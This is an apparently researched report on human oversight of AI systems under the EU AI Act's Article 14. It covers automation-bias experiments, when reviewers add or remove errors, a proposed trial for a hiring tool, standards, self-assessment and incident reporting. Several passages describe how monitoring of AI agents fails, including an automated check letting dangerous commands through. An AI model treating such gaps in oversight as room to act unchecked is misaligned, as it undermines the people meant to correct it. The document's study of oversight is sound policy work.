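Experienced users supervise AI agents differently from newer ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. Over a similar span, the share of the agent's turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

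That is plausible, but an interruption is not the same as a caught error. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), then because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). People who skip approvals also have more left to interrupt, since they have not screened each action beforehand. On Anthropic's public API, people were involved in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, where a mistake would presumably be harder to spot afterwards. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand.

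### What helps an overseer

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but the evidence that they work is weak. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had a breakdown of every grade and still passed on the bias. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that showing doctors the model's reasoning did not reduce the harm done by its biased answers, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, which is not very surprising, because a language model can defend a wrong diagnosis as fluently as a right one.

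Warnings have been tested less than their popularity suggests. Gaudeul and colleagues warned everyone who used the generic AI, so they had no unwarned group for comparison. Wilson and colleagues studied a related measure, a test of participants' unconscious associations between race and status. People who took it before choosing candidates shifted about 13 points towards candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. The researchers suggest that such training could reduce the spread of AI bias, but their results do not quite support this. The test shifted people's choices in general without clearly reducing the AI's influence, and none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

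Reducing the number of decisions looks more promising because the programmers' attention faded so quickly. More time per decision may also help, but Wilson and colleagues didn't test this, since they gave everyone the same four minutes.

Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that physicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own view, and that their deference was particularly strong when an explanation came first. An employer could therefore make recruiters record their own ranking before the tool shows its ranking. This would be very easy to program, but it would give up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

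Several professionals in the European study complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right. Such feedback is hard to get in hiring, because an employer never finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed. Practice without feedback may help little. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to ignore bad recommendations, despite an explanation and several rounds with the system.

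In the same article's examples of successful oversight, human operators took over from self-driving cars heading into danger, and child welfare experts in the UK corrected mistaken algorithmic advice. These overseers had information of their own. The operator could see the road, and a child welfare expert may know things about a family that are not in the data. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, found that human judgement in lending was most valuable when a case was ambiguous. People defer more when independent checking is difficult. A pilot who doubts that the aircraft has begun its descent can look at the altimeter, but a caseworker has no comparable instrument for checking whether a claimant is eligible.

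### When the system is better or faster than its overseer

As a system becomes more accurate, its overseer has fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions that they could mistakenly overturn. Suppose a system makes yes-or-no decisions and is right with probability *a*. Its overseer catches a share *c* of its errors but overturns a share *f* of its correct decisions. The final accuracy is *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*, so oversight improves accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*c* is larger than *a* × *f*.

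Take an overseer who catches half of all errors and wrongly overturns just 2% of correct decisions. In 10,000 decisions, the results would be:

| System's accuracy | Errors caught | Correct decisions spoiled | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,000 | 160 | 840 more correct |
| 90% | 500 | 180 | 320 more correct |
| 99% | 50 | 198 | 148 fewer correct |
| 99.9% | 5 | 200 | 195 fewer correct |

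Once the system is right about 96% of the time, this overseer does more harm than good, despite being as competent as before. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they seldom are. If a missed error could kill a patient and a needless override only delays treatment by an hour, the overseer may be worth having even when the system is right 99% of the time. But the table also overstates the overseer's value by assuming that they keep catching half of the errors. People probably look less closely after watching a system be right hundreds of times, and the programmers' catch rate fell within a single session.

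AI systems already outperform doctors on some tasks. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, although the model scored higher on its own. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites later trials, one of which found a modest improvement, while others suggest larger benefits when doctors have AI training or a workflow built around collaboration.

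The gap in skill between AI and doctors has become large on hard cases. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists managed 15.9% on a subset of them. On such cases, a doctor has little reason to trust her own diagnosis over the model's. She can still notice when the patient does not match the description the model received, but that is a narrower job than "oversight" implies.

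Speed creates a separate problem. The median turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts work to when it stops, lasts about 45 seconds. If one person ran ten agents and every turn took that long, a turn would end every four or five seconds. The longest turns have exceeded 45 minutes, by which time an agent may have taken many actions that nobody has reviewed.

Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, rather than approving every action. This works best where people can undo the damage, and the company estimated that only 0.8% of the actions on its public interface were irreversible. A person or an automated system must also notice the problem. Companies can give routine checks to a second AI system and leave people to catch what it misses, but those may be the problems people are worst at catching. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated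 check let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the human testers had refused only six of those.

People may oversee AI better by reviewing decisions in bulk than one at a time. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring outcomes for bias and reviewing people's overrides as well as the AI's advice. In both hiring experiments, no participant could have seen the bias in a single pair of applicants. An analyst who compared selection rates over several hundred decisions would have found it, but some applicants would already have missed out on the job.

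### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, had drawn a harsher conclusion from earlier evidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 policies and argued that they share two flaws. First, they assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, which most research contradicts. Second, because the public and officials trust the safeguard, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial systems they might otherwise reject. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the caseworker who approved the decision.

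The arrangement is also odd because agencies often buy an algorithm expecting it to judge better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to correct its judgement.

Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case. Walter (2023) made a similar proposal for the draft AI Act, arguing that nobody should rely on oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm.

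The experiments published since 2021 mostly support Green's first point, but they cannot establish the second, which is a claim about politics. Without a duty to provide oversight, an agency might buy the same system and run it with no human involved. Green would presumably answer that the absence of a human would at least be visible and people could object to it, though it is hard to know whether they would object in time.

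Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, treats fairness partly as accountability and empathy, and notes that the EU's Court of Justice has linked fairness to human intervention in automated decisions. Someone who loses a benefit may want a person to hear their side, give reasons and take responsibility for the result. They could reasonably want this even if the person made at least as many mistakes as the machine, and an error rate would not measure what they gained.

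This is a good argument for involving people, but it does not justify the kind of oversight that Green criticises. A caseworker who approves a refusal in three seconds has not heard the claimant's side. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) disputes the assumption that human review of the output is enough to preserve accountability. A caseworker with the time and authority to reconsider a refusal on appeal would probably do more for the claimant's dignity than one who glances at every case beforehand.

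Agencies could offer both, but success at one would not excuse failure at the other. Oversight under Article 14 is meant to reduce risks, so a provider whose overseers miss most of the system's harmful errors can't defend its design by saying that claimants had a sympathetic person to talk to.

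## How could compliance with Article 14 be tested?

Article 14 does not specify what evidence would show that a system allows effective oversight, so a provider that wants to show this must first decide what evidence to use. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect future practice to fall somewhere between two extremes. At one, an auditor uses a checklist of features and procedures. At the other, researchers have overseers use the system and measure whether they catch its mistakes.

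### Checklists and trials with people

Langer and colleagues give a sample checklist with three items, taken almost directly from Article 14. The items are that the overseer has been made aware of the tendency to trust AI too much, that the overseer has had adequate training, and that the system has a stop button. An auditor could check all three quickly, and a missing stop button would be good evidence that the system does not comply.

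A fully ticked checklist proves much less. The first two items show that the overseer has had a briefing and a course, but not that they can spot a wrong output. All the doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed such a course, and those who received flawed advice still did worse than those who did not.

A longer checklist would not solve this. Langer and colleagues point out that auditors could keep adding requirements indefinitely, such as particular skills for the overseer or a maximum shift length, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat the check. A limit on shift length is useful only if someone has already found out how long people stay attentive, so a good checklist depends on earlier experiments.

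In a trial, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Researchers can also give similar groups different versions of the interface. If recruiters with the same workload catch twice as many errors on one version of a screen as on another, the screen is the likely reason. This comparison suits Article 14 particularly well because the article makes the provider responsible for the product, not for how tired a customer's staff are.

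Trials require expertise, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another. The provider may also have to repeat a trial after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with trials, for example by adding a trial when the checklist result is unclear. This would save money, but a system can clearly pass a checklist even if its overseers miss nearly all of its errors. It would be better to decide whether to add a trial based on how much harm the system could do. The checklist should still come first, to avoid paying for a trial of a system that has no override button.

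### Counting false alarms as well as catches

Suppose a caseworker reviews 1,000 of an AI system's decisions on benefit claims, and 50 of them are wrong. She catches 30 of the 50, which is better than most overseers did in recent experiments. But she also overturns 95 of the 950 correct decisions.

| | System alone | System with caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| System's errors that stand | 50 | 20 |
| Correct decisions overturned | 0 | 95 |
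| Total wrong decisions | 50 | 115 |

The overseer more than doubles the number of wrong decisions. A test that measured only the share of the system's errors she caught would score her at 60% and might well pass the system.

Now suppose a more cautious colleague catches only 15 of the errors but overturns just five correct decisions. The total number of wrong decisions falls to 40, so he improves on the system even though he catches half as many errors as she does. A caseworker who reversed every output would catch all 50 errors but get the other 950 claims wrong. A test that counted only caught errors would therefore favour overly suspicious caseworkers, as well as the constantly doubtful systems that Laux and Ruschemeier feared providers might build.

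So a test also has to count false alarms and compare the final decisions with those the system would have made alone. This comparison needs no extra participants, because the researchers already know which outputs are wrong and only have to count them.

Weighting mistakes by their seriousness could change the result. The first caseworker would do more good than harm if letting one of the system's errors stand were more than about 3.2 times as harmful as overturning a correct decision (95 divided by 30). A tester can reasonably use such a weighting, but should set it before seeing the results. Otherwise, the provider could choose a ratio that gives a pass. Langer and colleagues give a similar warning about audits in general: a company could justify any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one.

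### A trial for the ranking tool

Aviation's scenario-based assessment could be adapted to the job-applicant tool the retailer bought. In this example, the tool labels each applicant "suitable" or "low fit". The numbers below are illustrative, since no law or published standard sets them.

1. **Choose the overseers.** The provider recruits 20 people who resemble its customers' staff, including experienced recruiters and shop managers who rarely hire. It leaves out its own employees, who know the tool too well.
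2. **Prepare the answers.** Each participant gets 200 realistic but fictional applications. Three hiring specialists have separately judged which applicants meet the job's stated requirements.
3. **Plant the errors.** Ten of the 200 labels are wrong. This 5% rate matches the accuracy that the provider has measured and must report in its instructions. The errors are also of the kinds the tool really makes, such as misreading a foreign diploma.
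4. **Copy the normal workload.** Participants have two minutes per application, the pace the retailer expects, and the usual interruptions. The work takes almost seven hours, long enough to show whether their attention fades.
5. **Debrief.** Observers ask each participant open questions about the errors they missed, such as "How did you decide on this one?" A recruiter who never opened the CV needs a different remedy from one who noticed the diploma but assumed the tool knew better.
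6. **Apply a pass criterion written in advance.** For instance, the final decisions must contain at least a quarter fewer errors than the tool's own labels, with no worse results for applicants who have foreign qualifications.

The criterion is stricter than it looks because it leaves little room for overturning correct labels. The participants would make 4,000 decisions in total, and 200 of the labels would be wrong. If they caught 60% of the wrong labels, 80 errors would remain. To finish with no more than 150 errors, they could overturn at most 70 of the 3,800 correct labels, or fewer than one in fifty.

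This trial needs more people than a cockpit trial. A few crews can expose a design flaw, but everyone expects some errors to get through with the ranking tool, so the trial has to estimate how many. Even with 200 planted errors, the estimated catch rate would be uncertain by about seven percentage points either way, and by more if the participants differed a lot. The provider should also check individual results, since the average could look decent even if two people approved everything.

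The participants would spend about 133 hours on the trial in total, far less than the 900 hours of test flying for the A321XLR, although preparing good fictional applications could easily take longer than the trial. This effort seems reasonable for a tool that many employers will use on thousands of applicants, but a small provider that updates its product every month would find it much harder to manage.

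### Rare errors and disputed answers

The sketch works partly because the tool is wrong fairly often. If it made one error in 1,000 decisions, the 20 participants would meet about four errors between them, too few to estimate a catch rate. Seeing 50 errors at that rate would take 50,000 decisions and almost 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. The provider could plant errors more often, but people who find a mistake every few minutes have a reason to keep looking. Running the trial at several error rates would give some idea of whether the catch rate falls as errors become rarer, but any figure for one error in 1,000 would still be a guess.

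The answers may also be disputed. Fairness has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once, so Langer and colleagues doubt that every requirement can become a testable standard. Even apart from fairness, hiring specialists will disagree about many applicants. If the provider keeps only the applications on which all three agree, it will test its overseers on the easier cases, and the results will overstate how well they perform.

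The provider can test for bias without deciding who deserved an interview, because CVs that differ only in the name should fare equally well on average. It could give different recruiters the same CV under different names, have the tool favour one group, and check whether the recruiters' choices follow the tool. This would reveal the bias but not identify which applicants had lost out.

### Different workplaces and people who know about the test

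Langer and colleagues argue that oversight depends on its context. In their example, a person watching over an autonomous vehicle has to stay alert for long periods, while one reviewing credit decisions may need training in ethical reasoning. Even the same product can be used in very different workplaces. The retailer's recruiter has two minutes per application, while a shop owner with thirty CVs may have a whole evening to read them.

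The provider could state the conditions under which its trial succeeded, such as no more than 30 applications an hour, and leave large deployers to run a short check of their own. A shop owner who hires twice a year cannot run a meaningful check because she is the only overseer, so the provider's trial has to include people like her.

People who know they are being tested probably take more care than usual. Anthropic disguised the purpose of its experiment, but its testers still knew they were in a study. Planting errors in people's real work would be more natural but riskier.

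In its guide to human oversight, Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) proposes a "forced error" mode that makes the system produce some wrong outputs. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and later in training. The agency advises using it only in a test environment, because a planted error in live use could lead to a real one. In one of the guide's examples, a system proposes an amount of aid that does not fit a family's income and needs. The official has to notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right range.

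The objection to live testing rules it out for an insulin pump, another of the agency's examples, but is weaker for hiring. A fictional applicant with a wrong label would do little harm if the software removed the application before anyone drew up the final shortlist. Recruiters would know that some applications were fictional but not which ones, so they would have a lasting reason to read carefully.

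The forced error mode is the most practical official proposal so far for testing overseers, but the guide treats it mainly as a test of the people, whereas a cockpit trial tests the cockpit's design. If 16 of 20 recruiters miss the same misread diploma, the provider should probably change the screen rather than have them all retrained. AESIA has the deployer analyse people's responses but, in describing the mode, does not mention sending the results to the provider.

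The guide also lists 32 documents that could help companies demonstrate compliance. Only one concerns forced errors, and it is a manual describing the function. A company could therefore produce every document on the list without recording whether anyone had caught a planted error.

The agency usually recommends that a person validate every action of a high-risk system, even when there are many. The testers in Anthropic's experiment grew less careful within a single session, so the recommendation should at least limit how many actions a person validates.

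### Standards and guidelines at the end of 2026

The Spanish guide is not binding and is meant to help companies until harmonised standards arrive. It refers to a draft that covered human oversight together with logging and transparency. The European drafters have since put oversight in a separate document, prEN 18229-3. DIN published the German edition on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October.

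The table of contents DIN has released suggests a practical document. The draft has clauses on how quickly a person must react, on overload, and on what to do when intervening in real time is technically infeasible. It also distinguishes between reviewing decisions afterwards, responding to alerts, and monitoring continuously, which is better than treating every overseer as someone who approves outputs one at a time.

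The draft's clause on testing for automation bias probably does not give a detailed method. That clause and the one on awareness together take up less than a page of a 29-page document. That is enough room to require a test and perhaps name a measure, but hardly enough to explain how many people to recruit, how often to plant errors or how to weigh false alarms. The draft also applies to every sector, so it could not easily set one pass mark for both insulin pumps and job applications.

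Following the finished standard gives a provider no legal presumption of compliance until the European Union cites that standard in its Official Journal. Marcelin (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, reports in *AI Act – Implementation timeline* that only one harmonised standard for the Act had appeared by October 2026 and the rest were still in development. The Commission announced that one, EN 18286, on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. EN 18286 covers quality management, so it concerns how a provider organises its work and does not set out how to test whether overseers catch errors.

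To speed up standardisation, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional procedure in October 2025. If the public comment stage ends positively, they skip the final formal vote on a draft and leave the comments for the next version. If the oversight draft goes through this procedure, a gap reported before 7 October could remain in the first standard. By contrast, when the FAA found a gap in EASA's draft guidance on section 25.1302, EASA fixed it before adopting the text.

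The process has also raised concerns about openness. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, published on 27 November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho calls on the Commission to address how these organisations work.

The international bodies ISO and IEC have a separate draft, which DIN published in Germany as *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) and which was open for comment until 16 February 2026. It may offer useful methods, but following an international standard does not by itself create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

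The Commission's guidelines do not yet cover this subject, and its draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk were late. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) gives their original due date as 2 February. The amended Act requires the Commission to write further guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which should cover the provider's duties under Article 14 and the deployer's duties under Article 26. They could help resolve the dispute over how responsibility for automation bias is divided. But the provision sets no date for them, although it requires guidelines on combining the Act with existing product laws by 1 August 2027.

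These guidelines would not bind a court. The European Commission (2026) acknowledges in its draft that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The postponed timetable

The AI Act originally gave providers of most high-risk systems two years to prepare, and three if the system was part of a regulated product. The EU extended both periods through a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The law firm Arthur Cox compared the old and new dates in May, when the EU institutions reached a provisional deal.

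| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III purposes, such as hiring and public benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The late standards were the most visible reason for the postponement. The Commission first wanted them by April 2025 and then by August 2025, and CEN and CENELEC missed both dates. The European Union also blamed delays in guidance and in common specifications, the technical rules that the Commission can adopt when standards are missing. Member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities and conformity assessment arrangements. Together, these delays could have raised compliance costs so much that lawmakers no longer thought the original date was justified.

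The Commission's proposal of November 2025 linked the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards, as the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. The final law uses fixed dates, which are easier for providers to plan around, but Article 14 will apply to hiring tools from December 2027 even if the oversight standard is unfinished. The German comment period ends less than 14 months before that date. In that time, the drafters have to finish the standard, the EU has to cite it, and providers will need time to run any tests it requires.

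Many existing systems will not have to meet the deadline. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before then, it can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so the welfare office's software will eventually be covered, but the retailer's ranking tool might never be.

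This gives providers a reason not to improve older tools. If a provider tested an older tool, found that recruiters missed most of its errors and redesigned the screen, the redesign might count as a significant change and bring the whole tool under the Act. Bombardier made much the same complaint about section 25.1302.

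## Who checks compliance, and what can they do about failure?

A regulator approves every new airliner design before it enters service, whereas most providers of high-risk AI will assess their own systems. The difference is smaller in practice, because aviation regulators let company employees make many of the decisions.

### Checks by company staff

No regulator has enough engineers to check every drawing and test result for a new airliner. The FAA therefore authorises people outside the agency, many of whom work for the manufacturer, to decide whether part of a design meets a particular rule. Some hold this authority personally, as designated engineering representatives. Others work in a company unit, which the FAA authorises as a whole. A chart for each technical field lists the decisions they may make.

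There was no chart for human factors when the FAA proposed section 25.1302 in 2011. Cessna told the FAA that it saw no clear path for delegating human factors findings, and that the agency had been unwilling to approve human factors specialists for the role. Applicants might therefore have to wait for one of the FAA's few specialists. Cessna added that EASA already had a way to delegate such findings, and it wanted the FAA to think the matter through before copying Europe's rule.

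In 2013 the FAA agreed that it needed a plan for formal delegation. It promised to write one after it finished defining the roles of all the human factors specialists in its certification service. Until then it would limit what company designees could approve, and its own staff would review designees' recommendations until the designees had shown the necessary knowledge and skill. The FAA called this typical for a new standard. In its reply, it set no date for the plan and did not promise to hire more specialists.

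The caution was sensible, because a designee's opinion that pilots will notice a change of mode is much harder to check from a desk than a calculation of the load on a wing, which an FAA engineer can repeat. The designee's employer also has a strong interest in the answer, a conflict of interest that became notorious after the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. But a designee does at least act for the regulator, which can review the decision or withdraw the designee's authority, whereas the provider of a hiring tool acts only for itself.

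### Which AI systems need an outside assessor?

Under the AI Act, a notified body is an outside assessor designated by a member state. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out the basic assessment routes, and the European Union revised the route for regulated products in July 2026.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III purposes other than biometrics, such as hiring and public benefits | The provider, with no notified body |
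| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics in all other cases | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own law |

Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. A manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI may do this only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for such systems, including Article 14. For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the notified body is replaced by a public market surveillance authority, which normally deals with products already on sale.

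Unless the missing standard on human oversight or a common specification is ready in time, every provider of a biometric system will need a notified body to assess the system, while providers of hiring tools will assess themselves regardless. The lack of an agreed method therefore brings closer scrutiny only to biometric systems, even though providers who have to invent their own test of oversight have the same reasons to make it easy in both fields.

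Self-assessment is mainly a review of documents. The provider checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, confirms that it designed the system as the documents describe, and then signs a declaration of conformity. If it ran a trial with recruiters and the results were poor, it does not have to show them to anyone outside the company before the tool goes on sale.

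Under Article 43, the Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring and the other Annex III purposes without a new law, after considering how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Their capacity is a constraint. Bodies that already assess products under other EU laws may assess the AI in them for now, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

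The arrangement for one small group of AI systems is closer to the aviation model. If a company builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose AI model, the Commission's AI Office is generally responsible for any outside assessment. The Commission must give the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, and can withdraw the work immediately if the body does it badly. The FAA has similar control over its designees, but a notified body does not employ the people whose product it assesses, although the provider does pay for the assessment.

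### Do AI authorities have human factors specialists?

Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to have permanent staff who understand AI technology, data, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards. Human factors is not on the list, although an authority could reasonably treat it as part of health and safety. In July, the European Union promised the AI Office "adequate resources" and allowed it to appoint independent experts, so the Office could bring in a human factors specialist for a single case.

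The same amendments contain 22 codes that define which systems a notified body may assess. Eleven refer to product laws, three to kinds of biometric system and eight to kinds of technology, such as systems that process text. None refers to how people work with the system. This is only weak evidence of a gap, because the codes describe systems rather than skills, and a good notified body might employ a psychologist anyway. But the codes give the authority that designates a notified body no reason to ask whether it has this kind of expertise.

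It is unclear how many such specialists the authorities have hired. A shortage would also be harder to notice than in aviation. Cessna feared a queue because a qualified person had to look at each cockpit before the FAA could approve it. Hiring tools will reach the market without waiting for such a review. The shortage would matter later, when an authority asks for a provider's trial results and has nobody who can judge whether the participants resembled real recruiters or whether the planted errors were too easy to spot.

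### A software update to an old airliner

Both systems have to decide when a changed product counts as a new one. In aviation, this question arises if, for example, a manufacturer updates the software of an airliner approved in 1995 so that the screen shows different codes for the autopilot's modes.

The changed product rule, section 21.101 of the American regulations, determines which version of each requirement the altered design must meet. The general principle is that current rules apply. The FAA lists four exceptions:

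- The change is not significant.
- The part of the aircraft in question is not affected by the change.
- Meeting the newer rule would not add materially to safety.
- Meeting it would be impractical, because the cost would be out of proportion to the benefit.

The FAA does not treat minor cockpit changes as significant, and new codes on an existing screen would probably be minor. The manufacturer would still need approval for the update, but under the aircraft's older requirements, which did not include section 25.1302. It would not have to show under that section that crews can understand the new codes or recover from misreading them, though it would if it replaced the whole cockpit.

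Without such exceptions, companies would have an incentive to keep old equipment rather than improve it, as Bombardier described. But the test measures how much the product has changed, which is a poor guide to how much the pilots' task has changed. For example, rewording the "VNAV SPD" code would be a small change to the product, but that code was some Boeing crews' only notice of a change in the descent.

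### A software update to a hiring tool

Under the AI Act, a change to a system is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose (Schnurr, 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*). The modified system is legally a new system and needs a new assessment, but under the Commission's general guidance on product law, the provider need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect. Recital 128 of the Act (reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm) gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples.

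Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. Some of CERRE's members contributed to the project. His main example is a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The right-hand column below applies his analysis, which leaves several of the cases open.

| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses the tool to choose staff for promotion, and adds attendance data and video analysis | Probably, because both the purpose and the functions are new |
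| The retailer uses it for every vacancy | Unclear, because the listed purpose is the same but more people are affected |
| The retailer retrains it on the last 12 months of applications | Probably not, if the original assessment set limits for this and the results stay within them |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | Unclear, because the risks may change although the code has not |
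| The provider replaces the underlying language model | Depends largely on whether the original assessment covered it |

A retailer that makes the first of these changes becomes the provider of the modified tool. It would then be responsible for designing the tool so that people can oversee it effectively, even if it has never written software. The July amendments make this easier by requiring the original provider to hand over the necessary documentation, describe known failures and give technical access for testing.

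Suppose the last change, a new language model, cuts the tool's errors from 5% to 1%. A recruiter who reviews 200 applications in a trial would then see two errors instead of ten. The remaining errors might also be different, perhaps fluent but false career summaries instead of misread diplomas. The old trial would therefore no longer show whether recruiters catch the tool's mistakes. On a natural reading of the definition, an update can affect compliance with Article 14 even if it makes the system more accurate, so the provider should test again.

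A provider might avoid a new assessment by planning ahead. Schnurr notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the original assessment, which determines how much later work counts as new. A provider cannot test a language model that does not exist yet, but it could commit in the original documents to repeating the trial with every new model and withdrawing any version that fails. That would be a better safeguard than arguing about definitions after each update. A vague statement that the provider "may update the model from time to time" should not count as planning.

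Under the Act, when a system keeps learning in use, changes in its behaviour are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the original assessment. A ranking tool might, for example, adjust itself to recruiters' choices within stated limits on accuracy. If recruiters tend to follow the tool, its own rankings would influence the choices it learns from, and its measured agreement with recruiters would rise whether or not its rankings got better.

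Updating an AI system can also impair one that relies on it. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and a second to warn nurses when a patient's condition worsens. The second uses the first's risk scores to set its alarm thresholds. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients, but the second then receives scores unlike those its maker tested it on. Its warnings may get worse even though neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

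The exemption for tools sold before the high-risk rules apply has its own, loosely worded test. One sentence of the European Union's explanation protects later copies of a system only while the design "remains unchanged", but the rule refers to "significant changes". A provider can't simply use the test for a substantial modification instead, because that test compares a system with its original assessment, which an older tool never had. The exemption resembles the treatment of older aircraft, but an airliner from 1995 met a full set of safety rules at the time, while an older hiring tool may have met no product rules on oversight.

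### How the authorities learn of a failure

Regulation 376/2014 requires European pilots and airlines to report a wide range of safety occurrences, generally within 72 hours. The list includes a crew's misinterpretation of an automation mode if it endangered the aircraft or could have done so, even if the crew recovered. The FAA's team drew much of its evidence in 1996 from near misses of this kind.

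After a serious accident, a body independent of the regulator and the manufacturer investigates. Its purpose is to prevent another accident rather than to assign blame, and it can criticise the regulator that approved the design. It cannot order changes, so Japan's investigators could only recommend that the French authorities review the A300's design. But because they worked for neither Airbus nor a regulator that had approved the aircraft, they had no reason to end their inquiry once they found that the crew had breached the manual.

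Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident as soon as it has established that the system caused it or probably did. The outer limits run from the moment the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident:

- 15 days in general
- 10 days if someone has died
- 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure

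The provider then investigates its own system. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in any way that could interfere with a later search for the cause, much as investigators keep people away from wreckage. The authority has to take appropriate measures within seven days of the report. Japan's investigators took about two years to investigate the Nagoya crash, so an authority deciding within a week will often have to rely on the provider's own account.

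In hiring or benefits, the main difficulty is noticing a serious incident in the first place. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a ranking tool can qualify. But a rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, the recruiter sees a shortlist, and the provider may see neither. If nobody becomes aware of the incident, the reporting deadline never starts. The duty to report also covers only events that led to harm, so if a recruiter spots a strong applicant whom the tool ranked 212th and shortlists them, nobody has to report the tool's mistake.

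Providers must also monitor how their systems perform after sale, which could supply some of the missing data on near misses. A useful monitoring plan for the ranking tool would collect recruiters' corrections and have someone recheck a random sample of the applications the recruiters rejected. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for such plans. Its guidance on serious incidents was due on 2 August 2025, and it published a draft for comment on 26 September that year.

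### Ordering a repair

Aviation regulators fix dangerous designs through airworthiness directives, which are binding orders to inspect, change or stop using an aircraft or part. To issue one, the FAA has to find that the product is unsafe and that others of the same design are likely to have the same problem. It does not have to show that the design broke a rule. The authorities could therefore order a change to the A300's autopilot even though it had official approval. If the danger is serious enough, they can ground every aircraft of the type.

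National authorities will have comparable powers over AI. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, they can evaluate a system that presents a risk and, if it does not comply with the Act, require the company to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it. If the company does too little, they can provisionally restrict or ban the system and alert other countries. Article 82 lets them demand measures for a system that complies but still presents a risk, which is the closest equivalent to an airworthiness directive.

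An order about software could take effect much faster than the orders to change the A300's autopilot, because the provider of an online hiring tool can change every customer's screen overnight. But the correction might be a substantial modification, so an urgent repair could require a new conformity assessment. A recall also doesn't help the applicants the tool has already rejected. To help them, an authority would have to make the retailer reopen old decisions, and by then the job would usually have gone to someone else.

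Finding the users of an AI system is also harder. Every airliner has a registration number and a known operator. Providers must enter most Annex III systems in an EU database, but a private employer doesn't have to register that it uses one, so an authority would depend on the provider's customer list.

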